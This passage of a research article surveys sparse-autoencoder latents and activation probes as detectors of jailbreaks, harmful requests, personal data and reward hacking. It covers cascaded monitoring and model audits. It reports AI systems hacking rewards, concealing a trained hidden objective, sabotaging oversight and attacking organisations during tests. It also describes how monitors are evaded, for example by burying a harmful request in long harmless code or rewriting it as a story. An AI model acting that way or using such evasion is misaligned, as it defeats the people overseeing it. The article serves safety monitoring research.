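The positive results mostly come from classifiers that can use every latent. Gallifant and colleagues, for example, trained logistic regressions to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text from every latent's total activation over a text. These classifiers scored above 0.8 on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and above 0.85 on average with the 9B models. They often beat both of the study's baselines, a probe on the raw activations and a classifier based on word counts.

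Gallifant and colleagues also trained toxicity classifiers in one language and tested them in another. Classifiers trained on English were moderately less accurate in the other languages, and training on the target language always worked best. A classifier with thousands of latents may be able to use some that respond in both languages, which a detector built on the English "living room" latent can't do.

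They present their work partly as a response to conflicting evidence. They cite the AxBench benchmark (Wu et al., 2025) among the less favourable studies, as suggesting that SAEs may not be superior, though mainly for steering a model's behaviour.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports the most practical success. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. Missing personal data could cause serious harm, so recall mattered most. For privacy reasons, the detectors had to learn from artificial messages and work on real ones, in Japanese and English.

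Goodfire ran the messages through Llama 3.1 8B and trained classifiers to decide whether each token belonged to one of these types of personal data. Its SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on English and Japanese web text. The best classifier was a random forest for the SAE probe and XGBoost for the raw activations; both methods combine many decision trees. Goodfire also tested attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token.

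The switch from artificial to real messages was a large change for all the detectors, and the SAE probe kept its recall much better than the probes on raw activations did. It also beat the attention probes, even after Goodfire had tried many settings for them. But DeBERTa, a smaller language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task, matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data, and did better when finding at least half of the tokens was enough.

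Rakuten deployed the SAE probe, which is stronger evidence of practical value than a benchmark score. But Goodfire is an interpretability company reporting on work with a business partner, so it had a commercial interest in a good result. It still reports the comparison with DeBERTa and advises that fine-tuning is better in some settings. It also says the result surprised its researchers, because earlier comparisons, including one on deception, had mostly produced the opposite result.

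### Why the studies disagree

Some of the SAE's apparent successes come from comparing it with weak baselines. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the 113-task study, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong baseline. Pooling is the clearest example.

A 2024 Anthropic report, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, found a slight advantage for SAE probes over probes on raw activations. It used maximum pooling for both, taking the highest value across tokens for each latent and each number in the raw activations. This suits latents but not raw activations, where a single number usually mixes several concepts. The highest values also come from different tokens, so the pooled activations may not match the model's activations at any one token.

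Kantamneni and colleagues built a better pooled probe for raw activations. It learns two directions, q and v. With x_t for the activations at token t, the score for a text is

Σ_t a_t (x_t·v), where a_t = exp(x_t·q) / Σ_s exp(x_s·q)

The direction v measures the concept at each token, and q determines how much weight each token gets. The weights add up to 1. If one of ten tokens has a value of 4 along v and the other nine have 0, a plain average gives 0.4. If q assigns the relevant token a weight of 0.9, the score is 3.6.

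The SAE's record changed a great deal with the opponent:

| SAE probe reads | Raw-activation probe reads | Tasks the SAE probe won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen on validation data | Last token or weighted average, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

In the middle row, the SAE probe uses the whole text and the ordinary probe uses a single token. When both could use the whole text, the SAE probe won less than half as often. The team says it drew 60 tasks at random for the pooled tests, but the percentages exactly match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so they probably depend on a handful of tasks.

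The comparison by Gallifant and colleagues has the same imbalance as the middle row. Their SAE classifier used every token, while their raw-activation probe used only the last one. The SAE classifiers also often beat a word-count baseline that used the whole text, so the latents added something beyond word counts. But the study can't show that the latents were better than the raw activations, because no raw-activation probe used the same tokens.

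Pooling doesn't explain the Rakuten result, because Goodfire's main probes gave a separate verdict on each token, so the SAE probe and the raw-activation probe read activations from the same place. Goodfire suggests, among other explanations, that the change from artificial to real data may have been larger than in earlier studies. The Japanese text may also have helped the SAE probe, since Llama 3.1 does not officially support Japanese. On artificial data, the SAE probe beat the raw-activation probe in Japanese and in the mixed set but not in English alone. This comparison by language is rough, though, because the Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a different SAE.

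Goodfire also points to its SAE's modest width, which is eight times the number of activations, while earlier studies mostly used 32 times. A wider SAE may split concepts into more pieces, which would be harder to learn from a small training set. Kantamneni and colleagues found that width made little difference to SAE probes in ordinary conditions, which is some evidence against this explanation. They didn't vary width in their test with changed data, so it could still matter there.

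The choice of classifier may also account for part of the gap, though apparently not all of it. A decision tree splits on one number at a time. This works well if a latent stands for "phone number", but less well on raw activations, where the same information may be a weighted sum of thousands of numbers. The attention probes use weighted sums, and they came closer to the SAE probe than the tree-based probe did. However, Goodfire also tried logistic regression, which can learn such a sum, and found that XGBoost worked better on the raw activations.

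How researchers select latents probably matters too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes improved as they used more latents, and in the neutrino study some properties needed 256. Selecting latents by the difference in their average values between true cases and other texts also favors broad latents over narrow ones, which are the kind that absorption produces. Suppose one latent fires at strength 1 on half of the true cases, another fires at strength 5 on one true case in a hundred, and neither fires on other texts. The differences are 0.5 and 0.05, so the narrow latent ranks much lower even if it catches cases that no other latent does. A classifier over all latents can still use it if the training set includes enough of those rare cases.

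Label errors can also give a latent an advantage over trained probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fires on ungrammatical text and used it on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The sentences where the latent disagreed with the labels often looked ungrammatical. The team had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict differed from the original label in 25% of cases. On a corrected test set, the latent and the trained probes had about the same overall accuracy. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single latent did best, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then logistic regression on raw activations.

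This is probably because training teaches a probe the labellers' mistakes along with the concept, whereas the labels were used only to choose the latent. The size of the effect is uncertain because the language models may be wrong about some sentences, and a similar check with native speakers had found only 13% disagreement. Random errors gave no such advantage in the 113-task study. After randomly changing some labels from one type of personal data to another, however, Goodfire found that its SAE probe coped better than the raw-activation probe.

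### Detecting harm without harmful examples

A supervised probe needs examples of what it should detect, and new kinds of attack may not resemble those examples. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) trained detectors only on safe examples, about 206,000 for each of six language models. The detectors flag activity that is unusual compared with the safe ones.

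The simpler method records the latents active at the last token of the model's response. It groups safe examples with similar latents into 50 to 200 clusters and calculates the average of each cluster. It then assigns each new case to the nearest cluster and scores it by the total difference between its latents and that cluster's average, counting only the latents that fire most often on safe data. The detector flags cases with high scores because they are unlike the safe examples.

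The team tested the method on requests for harmful content, toxic language and jailbreaks. The table compares it with a supervised probe and with a Gaussian mixture, a standard statistical model of the safe data that uses the raw activations instead of an SAE. Recall is at a false-positive rate of 5%:

| Detector | Llama 3 8B: AUROC | Llama 3 8B: recall | Qwen3 8B: AUROC | Qwen3 8B: recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
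| Supervised probe | 0.972 | 91% | 0.993 | 96% |
| SAE clusters | 0.937 | 46% | 0.915 | 43% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.906 | 38% | 0.942 | 64% |

On Llama 3, the SAE method's AUROC is only 0.035 lower than the supervised probe's, but the method catches about half as many harmful cases as the probe. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a million mostly harmless texts would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

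The SAE's own contribution was small. Across the five larger models, the cluster method averaged an AUROC of 0.904 and the Gaussian mixture 0.903. A more elaborate SAE method, which adapts the SAE to each cluster, reached 0.909. SAE latents did help when the team held the rest of a method fixed. One existing technique's AUROC rose from 0.692 to 0.806 when SAE latents replaced its usual representation.

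A detector like this flags unfamiliar material even when it is harmless. Chen and colleagues added two new sets of harmless data, one of commonsense reasoning questions and one of ordinary requests for help. With the threshold still set for 5% false alarms on familiar data, the cluster method flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless cases, depending on the model.

They fixed this with a small labelled sample. Harmful cases and unfamiliar harmless ones tended to fall into different clusters, so rescaling the scores in each cluster could raise the scores of harmful cases and lower those of harmless ones. With labels for 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data, the cluster method flagged at most 4.1% of the remaining unfamiliar harmless cases. Its recall was 68% to 98%, compared with 80% to 95% for the supervised probe.

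The repair requires labelling only 1% of the new harmless data, but that is still about 540 examples. The labelled sample also came from the same two sources as the test cases, so another unfamiliar source could cause the same problem. Chen and colleagues don't recommend their detectors as a replacement for supervised ones. They warn that an operator overwhelmed by false alarms may loosen the threshold and then miss more real harm.

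### What latents offer besides accuracy

An SAE can still be useful where a probe would be more accurate, because it can be trained before anyone decides what to detect. Goodfire describes its SAE as a set of tools that a company can train once and use for many tasks. Training an SAE takes far more compute than training one probe, but its latents are then available whenever someone needs a new detector. People can also search the latents for concepts they had not thought to label, which is a separate use from detecting a known concept.

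Choosing a latent still takes some labelled examples, because the automated descriptions can be wrong. In the 113-task study, one latent detected places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989. Its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so searching the descriptions for "Italy" would not have found it.

People can also inspect the latents behind a classification. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82 and fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. This led them to discover that the ChatGPT texts in the dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. A detector trained on this data could score well on it but be useless on other text.

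An ordinary probe can reveal the same flaw. When the team ran their logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE's advantages here are mostly practical. Public collections already describe many latents, and an SAE probe shows several separate influences rather than the single combined direction of an ordinary probe.

Separate units also let someone correct a classifier without collecting new labels. Marks describes an experiment on a classifier that relied on gender when it should have used other information. Once researchers knew about the problem, they could remove the latents related to gender without any examples labelled for gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Marks still expects removing latents to help where no such shortcut exists.

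Inspection may not require an SAE. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that a model's own neurons are already understandable units. The hypothesis is based partly on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, in which roughly 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main job.

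## An imperfect detector as a first filter

A detector that misses cases and raises false alarms can still be useful if a more accurate check follows it. In a cascade, the detector scores every session and forwards the suspicious ones to a slower second stage, either a language model or a person. The detector adds very little computation because it reads activations that the monitored model already computes to answer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a probe needs about a millionth of the computation of a medium-sized language model reading the same text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking every session with a model as capable as the monitored one could double the cost.

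### Two stages in numbers

Suppose someone misuses the model in 100 of a million sessions. The first stage has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Of the sessions it receives, the second stage catches 90% of those with misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that are bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
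| Forwarded by the first stage | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Flagged by the second stage | 81 | 50 | 62% |

The cascade's recall is the first stage's recall multiplied by the second stage's recall on the sessions it receives, which here is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The first stage forwards more than 500 harmless sessions for every bad one. That is too many false alarms to justify suspending accounts, but here each one only leads to one more check.

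If the second stage ran on all million sessions, it would catch 90 bad ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. The cascade catches nine fewer bad sessions, but it runs the second stage on only a twentieth of the sessions and raises a twentieth of the false alarms.

The estimated reduction in false alarms may be too optimistic because it assumes that the second stage is as reliable on forwarded sessions as on ordinary ones. The first stage forwards sessions that look suspicious, and the second stage may be more likely to flag those by mistake. In the worst case, the first stage forwards all 1,000 harmless sessions that the second stage would flag. The cascade then saves work but removes no false alarms, and its precision is about 7% instead of 62%. The second stage's false-positive rate therefore needs to be measured on forwarded sessions, not on a random sample of traffic.

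The first stage's threshold sets an upper limit on recall, since the second stage can't catch a session it never receives. The next table keeps the second stage the same and gives the first stage a stricter or a looser threshold:

| First stage's recall | First stage's false-positive rate | Sessions forwarded | Bad sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.5% | 5,070 | 63 | 5 |
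| 90% | 5% | 50,085 | 81 | 50 |
| 97% | 20% | 200,077 | 87 | 200 |

Moving from the first row to the second requires about 2,500 additional checks for each additional bad session caught, and moving from the second to the third requires about 24,000. A first stage should favour recall over precision, but only until catching another bad session takes more checking than it is worth. That point comes much sooner if a person does the second-stage checks.

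In 2026, Anthropic used a cascade to look for incidents in which its models had reached the internet during tests and attacked real organisations. The first stage searched the text of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, rather than reading activations. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the first stage forwarded. An earlier, narrower search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. A second stage could not have caught that incident, because it reviews only what the first stage forwards.

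The wider scan found all four known incidents. This is encouraging but weak evidence of high recall, because a method that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. Anthropic knew about these incidents from earlier searches, so they may also be easier to find than any that remain.

### Forwarding the uncertain cases

McKenzie and colleagues built a cascade to detect high-stakes interactions, such as medical or investment advice, where the model's words or actions could have serious consequences. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, using examples written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets that included medical notes, conversations about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o also labelled the test examples, and the team checked some of the labels by hand.

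The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. The test was somewhat easier than live traffic because the researchers had removed the ambiguous cases.

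They suggest running the probe as a first filter at a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, where it catches many more cases. This would save less than the probe's low cost suggests, because the probe would still forward 200,000 to 400,000 of every million harmless sessions. The second stage would therefore cost a fifth to two fifths of what it would without a filter.

Their cascade sends the language model the sessions the probe is least certain about, rather than those with the highest scores. They rank all sessions by the probe's score, select a chosen percentage nearest the middle, and average the two models' scores for that group. The other sessions keep the probe's score. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for the task performed as well when combined with the probe and run on 40% of the sessions as it did alone on all of them. For every language model except the most expensive, the combination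 performed better than either the probe or the language model alone. This was true even for a small language model that performed worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes.

The middle of the ranking was a good place to look for uncertain cases because half of the test examples were high-stakes. It would be a poor place to look when misuse is rare. If 1 session in 10,000 is bad, the sessions in the middle are ordinary and harmless, and the doubtful ones are near the top. Forwarding the middle 10% (the 45th to 55th percentiles) to the language model would leave out nearly all the sessions worth checking.

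Two fixed thresholds avoid this problem. The cascade ignores sessions below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one without a second check, and forwards the rest to the second stage. In the example of a million sessions, suppose 40 of the 90 bad sessions that the first stage detects also exceed the upper threshold, along with 1 in 100,000 harmless ones. The cascade flags those 40 immediately, and the second stage catches 45 of the other 50. The number of bad sessions caught rises from 81 to 85, because the second stage can no longer miss any of the 40 most obvious cases, and the number of harmless sessions flagged rises from about 50 to 60. The second stage has only 50 fewer sessions to check, so when misuse is rare, the upper threshold improves recall but barely reduces the second stage's workload.

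McKenzie and colleagues also tested how much a probe gains from examples of the data it will meet in use. They trained it on the artificial examples and then continued the training on examples from the target datasets, half of them high-stakes. Adding 32 such examples already improved its AUROC, and with more it overtook the best language model they had tested with prompts alone. Even with 256 target examples, a probe that had started from the artificial data still did better than one trained only on the target data. (They didn't give the language models the same additional training, so a fair comparison might be closer.)

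In a working cascade, the second stage can supply examples of this kind without extra labeling work, because it labels every session it checks. But it checks only the sessions that the first stage forwarded. Training a probe on them can reduce false alarms, but it won't do much to reduce misses. Examples of missed cases have to come from somewhere else, such as staff who deliberately try to get harmful requests past the probe.

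### Probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble legitimate security work and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programming.

Length caused the most serious failures. The team trained most of its probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They made long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of harmless code. The results depended mainly on how each probe combined its readings from different tokens:

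| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, using the highest values instead of a weighted average | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest average over short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
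| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The first three probes fail in ways that follow from how they pool values across tokens. Averaging dilutes the signal from a short harmful request, and taking the highest value causes false alarms on long harmless prompts. The fourth probe computes a weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest, which largely avoids both problems.

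The four probes differ by about five percentage points on short attacks, so testing them only on short prompts would not show that two of them miss most of the long attacks. A detector built on an SAE latent also has to combine the latent's values across tokens, so it could fail in the same way.

Kramár and colleagues then put the windowed probe in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade made the fewest errors when it sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, fewer than either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting still made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the improvement in accuracy.

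These comparisons use a combined error score that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. That weighting suits a detector whose alarms have immediate consequences, and it raises the probe's threshold. The windowed probe has an error of 2.6% and Flash 2.0%, but the probe misses 26% of attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation (Flash misses 14%) and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories (Flash misses 21%). A lower threshold would probably be better if the probe were used only to select which traffic to send to Flash.

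Google has deployed probes based on this work in public versions of Gemini. However, Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Layers that miss different cases

Adding a second detector can either raise or lower recall, depending on how the two are connected. In series, a case counts as caught only if both detectors flag it. In parallel, either one is enough. The attacks rewritten as stories show how much this matters. The windowed probe caught 58% of them and Flash 79%, but those two figures don't determine how many they would catch together:

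| | All the probe's catches are also Flash's | Misses are independent | No attack escapes both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both must flag the attack (series) | 58% | 46% | 37% |
| Either can flag the attack (parallel) | 79% | 91% | 100% |

When the detectors are in series, it is better for their misses to overlap, because an attack that both miss costs the cascade only one case. When they are in parallel, it is better for their misses to be different. If a first detector has recall R₁ and a second one in parallel catches a share r of the cases the first misses, their combined recall is

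R₁ + (1 − R₁)r

As with several latents, the second detector's overall recall doesn't matter here, only its recall on the cases that the first one misses.

Two detectors are likely to share misses if they depend on the same information. If a disguised request leads the model to treat a cyberattack as fiction, every detector that reads the model's activations may miss it. McKenzie and colleagues found that harmless material around a harmful request lowered their probe's score, as when someone asked for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions for harassing people on the street. The probe also failed on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". A language model that reads the text might recognise both kinds of prompt, but finding out requires running it on cases that the probe misses.

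Running a language model in parallel on every session would use the compute that a first filter is meant to save. A more practical design runs several detectors that need little compute in parallel, then has the language model check only the sessions that at least one of them flags. The detectors need to miss different sessions from one another, and the language model needs to be accurate on the sessions they forward.

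A cascade has more chances to catch misuse when the same person tries repeatedly, unless that person has found a topic or wording that the first stage always misses. Even if a later attempt raises an alarm, the model may already have answered a harmful request.

### Probes or latents

Most of the activation monitors that companies and researchers have described for this role are probes on raw activations, including those by McKenzie and colleagues and those for Gemini. McKenzie and colleagues say they chose probes over SAEs because recent work had raised doubts about how reliable SAEs are for monitoring. Anthropic also uses probes as guardrails that flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user, according to Booth in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. OpenAI reportedly has activation classifiers that run on the model's internal activity at every token it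 generates and escalate worrying cases for further investigation.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes another set of probes, which detect when a model gets credit for a task by cheating, for example by exploiting a bug or copying a remembered solution. The models covered include Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi. Goodfire first found a direction that accompanies cheating by subtracting the average activations on one set of simple artificial code examples from the average on another. Like a probe's direction, it comes from labelled examples and doesn't require an SAE. Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the monitored model's written reasoning. Differences like this make a parallel layer worthwhile.

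To check what the direction meant, Goodfire looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about an AI system that hid information in images to cheat. These matches support the interpretation, but they also suggest that the detector could raise false alarms, because the direction may activate when a model merely reads about cheating. A second stage that reads the session could distinguish this from actual cheating.

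Reward hacking is also far more common than the misuse in the earlier example. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of attempts across three open models and three sets of tasks, using a broad definition that includes reasoning about hidden tests. At a base rate of 50%, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% has a precision of about 95%, compared with 0.2% when 1 session in 10,000 is bad. The same detector could work without a second stage for reward hacking but be unusable alone for the rarer misuse. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests of its probes would be valuable.

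SAEs have had a smaller role. Goodfire's detector of personal data for Rakuten is an SAE probe, which is a classifier trained on many latents rather than a single feature. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* found that SAE probes using each latent's highest value over the text beat probes on raw activations. These results don't show that one latent, chosen by its label, makes a good first filter.

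Suppose the latent from the earlier examples, with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, were the only first stage for the million sessions. It would forward about 1,070 sessions, and the second stage would catch 63 of the 100 bad ones while flagging about one harmless one. Very few sessions would need the second stage, and almost all those flagged would be bad, but the cascade would miss 37 bad sessions. Lowering the latent's threshold to −1 raised its recall to 80% and its false-positive rate to 1.2%. At that threshold, it would forward about 12,100 sessions and the second stage would catch 72 bad ones, still fewer than the 81 caught with the 90% detector. Under complete absorption, no threshold will recover the missing cases.

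The latent looks more useful alongside a probe. Suppose the probe is the first stage, with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and the cascade also forwards any session on which the latent fires. This adds at most about 1,000 harmless sessions to the 50,000 already forwarded. If the latent catches just one of the ten bad sessions that the probe misses, that catch requires about 1,100 checks, compared with about 24,000 per additional catch when the probe's threshold was loosened. If the latent's misses are independent of the probe's, it catches seven of the ten.

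The latent could also catch none of the probe's misses, since both use the same activations. The 113-task comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it let an SAE probe replace an ordinary probe but didn't measure how many of the ordinary probe's misses the SAE probe caught. The relevant measure for a latent in this role is its recall on cases that the existing first stage missed.

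## An imperfect detector in a model audit

A filter has to judge every session, but an audit only has to establish whether the model has a problem, such as a hidden objective or a habit of deceiving users. One clear example can show that it does, if a second method confirms the example. A feature that misses most cases may therefore be good enough for an audit, as long as it catches at least one.

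### One hit among many episodes

Suppose a model deceives its user in 30 of 10,000 recorded sessions, and a feature has a recall of only 20% on those sessions. If its misses are independent, the probability that it detects at least one of the 30 is 1 − 0.8³⁰, or about 99.9%. As the first stage of a cascade, the same feature would miss about 24 of them.

For a recall R and n independent episodes, the chance of at least one hit is

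1 − (1 − R)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of detecting the behaviour at least once, a feature with 20% recall needs 14 episodes, one with 5% recall needs 59, and one with 1% recall needs 299. Auditors can often make up for low recall by collecting more episodes, either by running the model for longer or by writing prompts that provoke the behaviour.

More data doesn't help if the misses are systematic, for instance because a narrower latent has absorbed the kind of deception that this model practises. The feature then finds nothing in 30 episodes or in 30,000. Many real cases will fall somewhere in between. Suppose the episodes come in groups, such as all those from one prompt template, and the feature fires either on every episode in a group or on none, with a 20% chance for each group:

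| How the 30 episodes are grouped | Chance of at least one hit |
| --- | --- |
| 30 independent episodes | 99.9% |
| 6 groups of 5 | 74% |
| 3 groups of 10 | 49% |
| 1 group of 30 | 20% |

The average recall is 20% in every row. An auditor may learn little more from thirty episodes of one template than from a single episode, so varying the topic, wording and situation helps more than running the same prompt again.

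The main drawback of false alarms is the time the auditor spends reading them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the feature would raise about 100 false alarms in the 10,000 sessions, along with six correct ones. An auditor reading the 106 flagged sessions in random order would reach the first real case after about 15, on average. Reading them helps only if the auditor can recognise a real case, and successful deception may look innocent.

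### Looking for concepts nobody has named

An auditor often doesn't know what to look for, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful in that situation. Some tasks start from a chosen concept, such as detecting the names of basketball players or making a model more sycophantic. Peng and colleagues accept that simpler methods usually do better at these, citing evidence that includes the 113-task study by Kantamneni and colleagues. In other tasks, the researcher is trying to find the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. For these, an SAE supplies a long but manageable list of candidates. The concept can be familiar, as long as the researcher didn't know beforehand that it was the answer.

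The headline example comes from earlier work by Movva and colleagues. They trained an SAE on embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise whole texts), selected the latents that best predicted how many people engaged with a headline, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis about what attracts readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

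Peng and colleagues argue that misses matter less when researchers use latents to suggest hypotheses. Once a latent has suggested that headlines about protests attract clicks, researchers can label the headlines for protests directly and stop using the latent. Even if it fired on only half of the protest headlines, the direct labels will still show whether the hypothesis is true. If researchers use the latent as the detector instead, no later step corrects its misses.

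The direct labels expose false discoveries, but they can't recover a concept that never made it onto the list, and a detector's misses make that omission more likely. For a rare concept, a latent with perfect precision and 20% recall has a correlation of about √0.2, or 0.45, with the concept. If its misses are unrelated to clicks, its correlation with clicks will be less than half the concept's, and the selection step may leave the latent out.

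Peng and colleagues discuss two other objections. The first is that the most important problems may involve known concepts, in which case being useful for discovery wouldn't justify much more work on SAEs. The second is that the division is too sharp, because SAEs could also become competitive on known concepts. Peng and colleagues explicitly leave that possibility open.

### The toxic persona latent

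Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after further training on insecure code, also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to look for its cause. They produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

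To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on 44 test prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They tested 1,000 latents from this ranking by steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations and observing how the answers change. They kept the ten latents that most strongly made the original model misaligned. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models' activations made them less misaligned.

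The latent with the strongest effect had ranked tenth. The texts that activated it most were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and it also fired strongly on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other latents concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Someone who knew only that the training data contained insecure code or bad car advice probably would not have guessed any of these labels.

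The rise in the toxic persona latent's average activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This is weak evidence of the error rate on new models, because Wang and colleagues had ranked the latents using nine of the same misaligned models, and one process had generated all the bad advice. A fairer test would use models that were not used to choose the latent and that became misaligned in some other way.

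Judging a whole model is also much easier than judging a single response, because the auditor can average over many tokens. Suppose a latent fires on 2% of tokens in an ordinary model and 3% in a misaligned one. A single token provides almost no evidence about which model produced it, but over 10,000 independent tokens the expected counts are 200 and 300, and that gap is about 4.5 times the standard deviation of the difference. An auditor can therefore reliably identify a changed model with a latent that has very low recall on individual responses.

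Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad training data in different proportions. When 5% of the data was bad, the misalignment score was still zero, but the toxic persona latent was clearly more active. Mild misalignment appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. Wang and colleagues see the latent's earlier increase in activity as a possible early warning.

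The tests found nothing wrong with the model at 5%, so the alarm there could have been false, but the tests could also have missed a problem. The latent also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but showed increased deception and sabotage of oversight in others, so at least one alarm of this kind pointed to a real problem.

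An auditor might even find the latent without a test that reveals the bad behaviour. When the team ranked the latents using only the text from the further training, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100 out of 2.1 million. An auditor could read 100 labels in an afternoon. Showing that a latent causes the behaviour is harder without a test for that behaviour, because the auditor needs to see what steering changes.

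Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour and a language model could grade it without much sampling. The additional training was also short and narrow, so the cause of the misalignment was likely to be among the largest changes in the model.

### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues set a harder test, in which the model concealed its objective. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. They first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as one for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that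 it was doing so.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them identified the objective. The fourth could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

In later experiments with AI agents as auditors, Bricken and colleagues found that the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the synthetic documents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) raises two concerns about this result. The SAE may have worked mainly as a search engine for incriminating documents. It may also lack latents for concepts that are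 rare in its training data, or that a model has learned by combining information from many documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then repeated the audit with an SAE trained only on generic data. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had access to different combinations of tools. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Adding the SAE did not reliably raise the success rate in any combination. The SAE revealed latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

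This result is the best challenge to the division Peng and colleagues propose. The auditor was looking for a concept it couldn't name in advance, which is where they expect SAEs to do well. A missing latent may do more harm in an audit than in detection. Someone detecting a known concept can notice that no latent fits and train a probe instead, but an auditor who doesn't know the concept can't tell that it is missing.

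The SAE's training data may therefore matter as much as whether anyone has named the concept. Villains and sarcastic narrators are common in ordinary text, so an SAE trained on such text is likely to have latents for them. It is less likely to have one for a fabricated finding about reward models, which is uncommon in that text. Two cases can't settle the question, and Peng and colleagues could fairly answer that a latent for chocolate in recipes was a useful discovery, even though it didn't reveal the objective behind it.

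### Natural language autoencoders and their inventions

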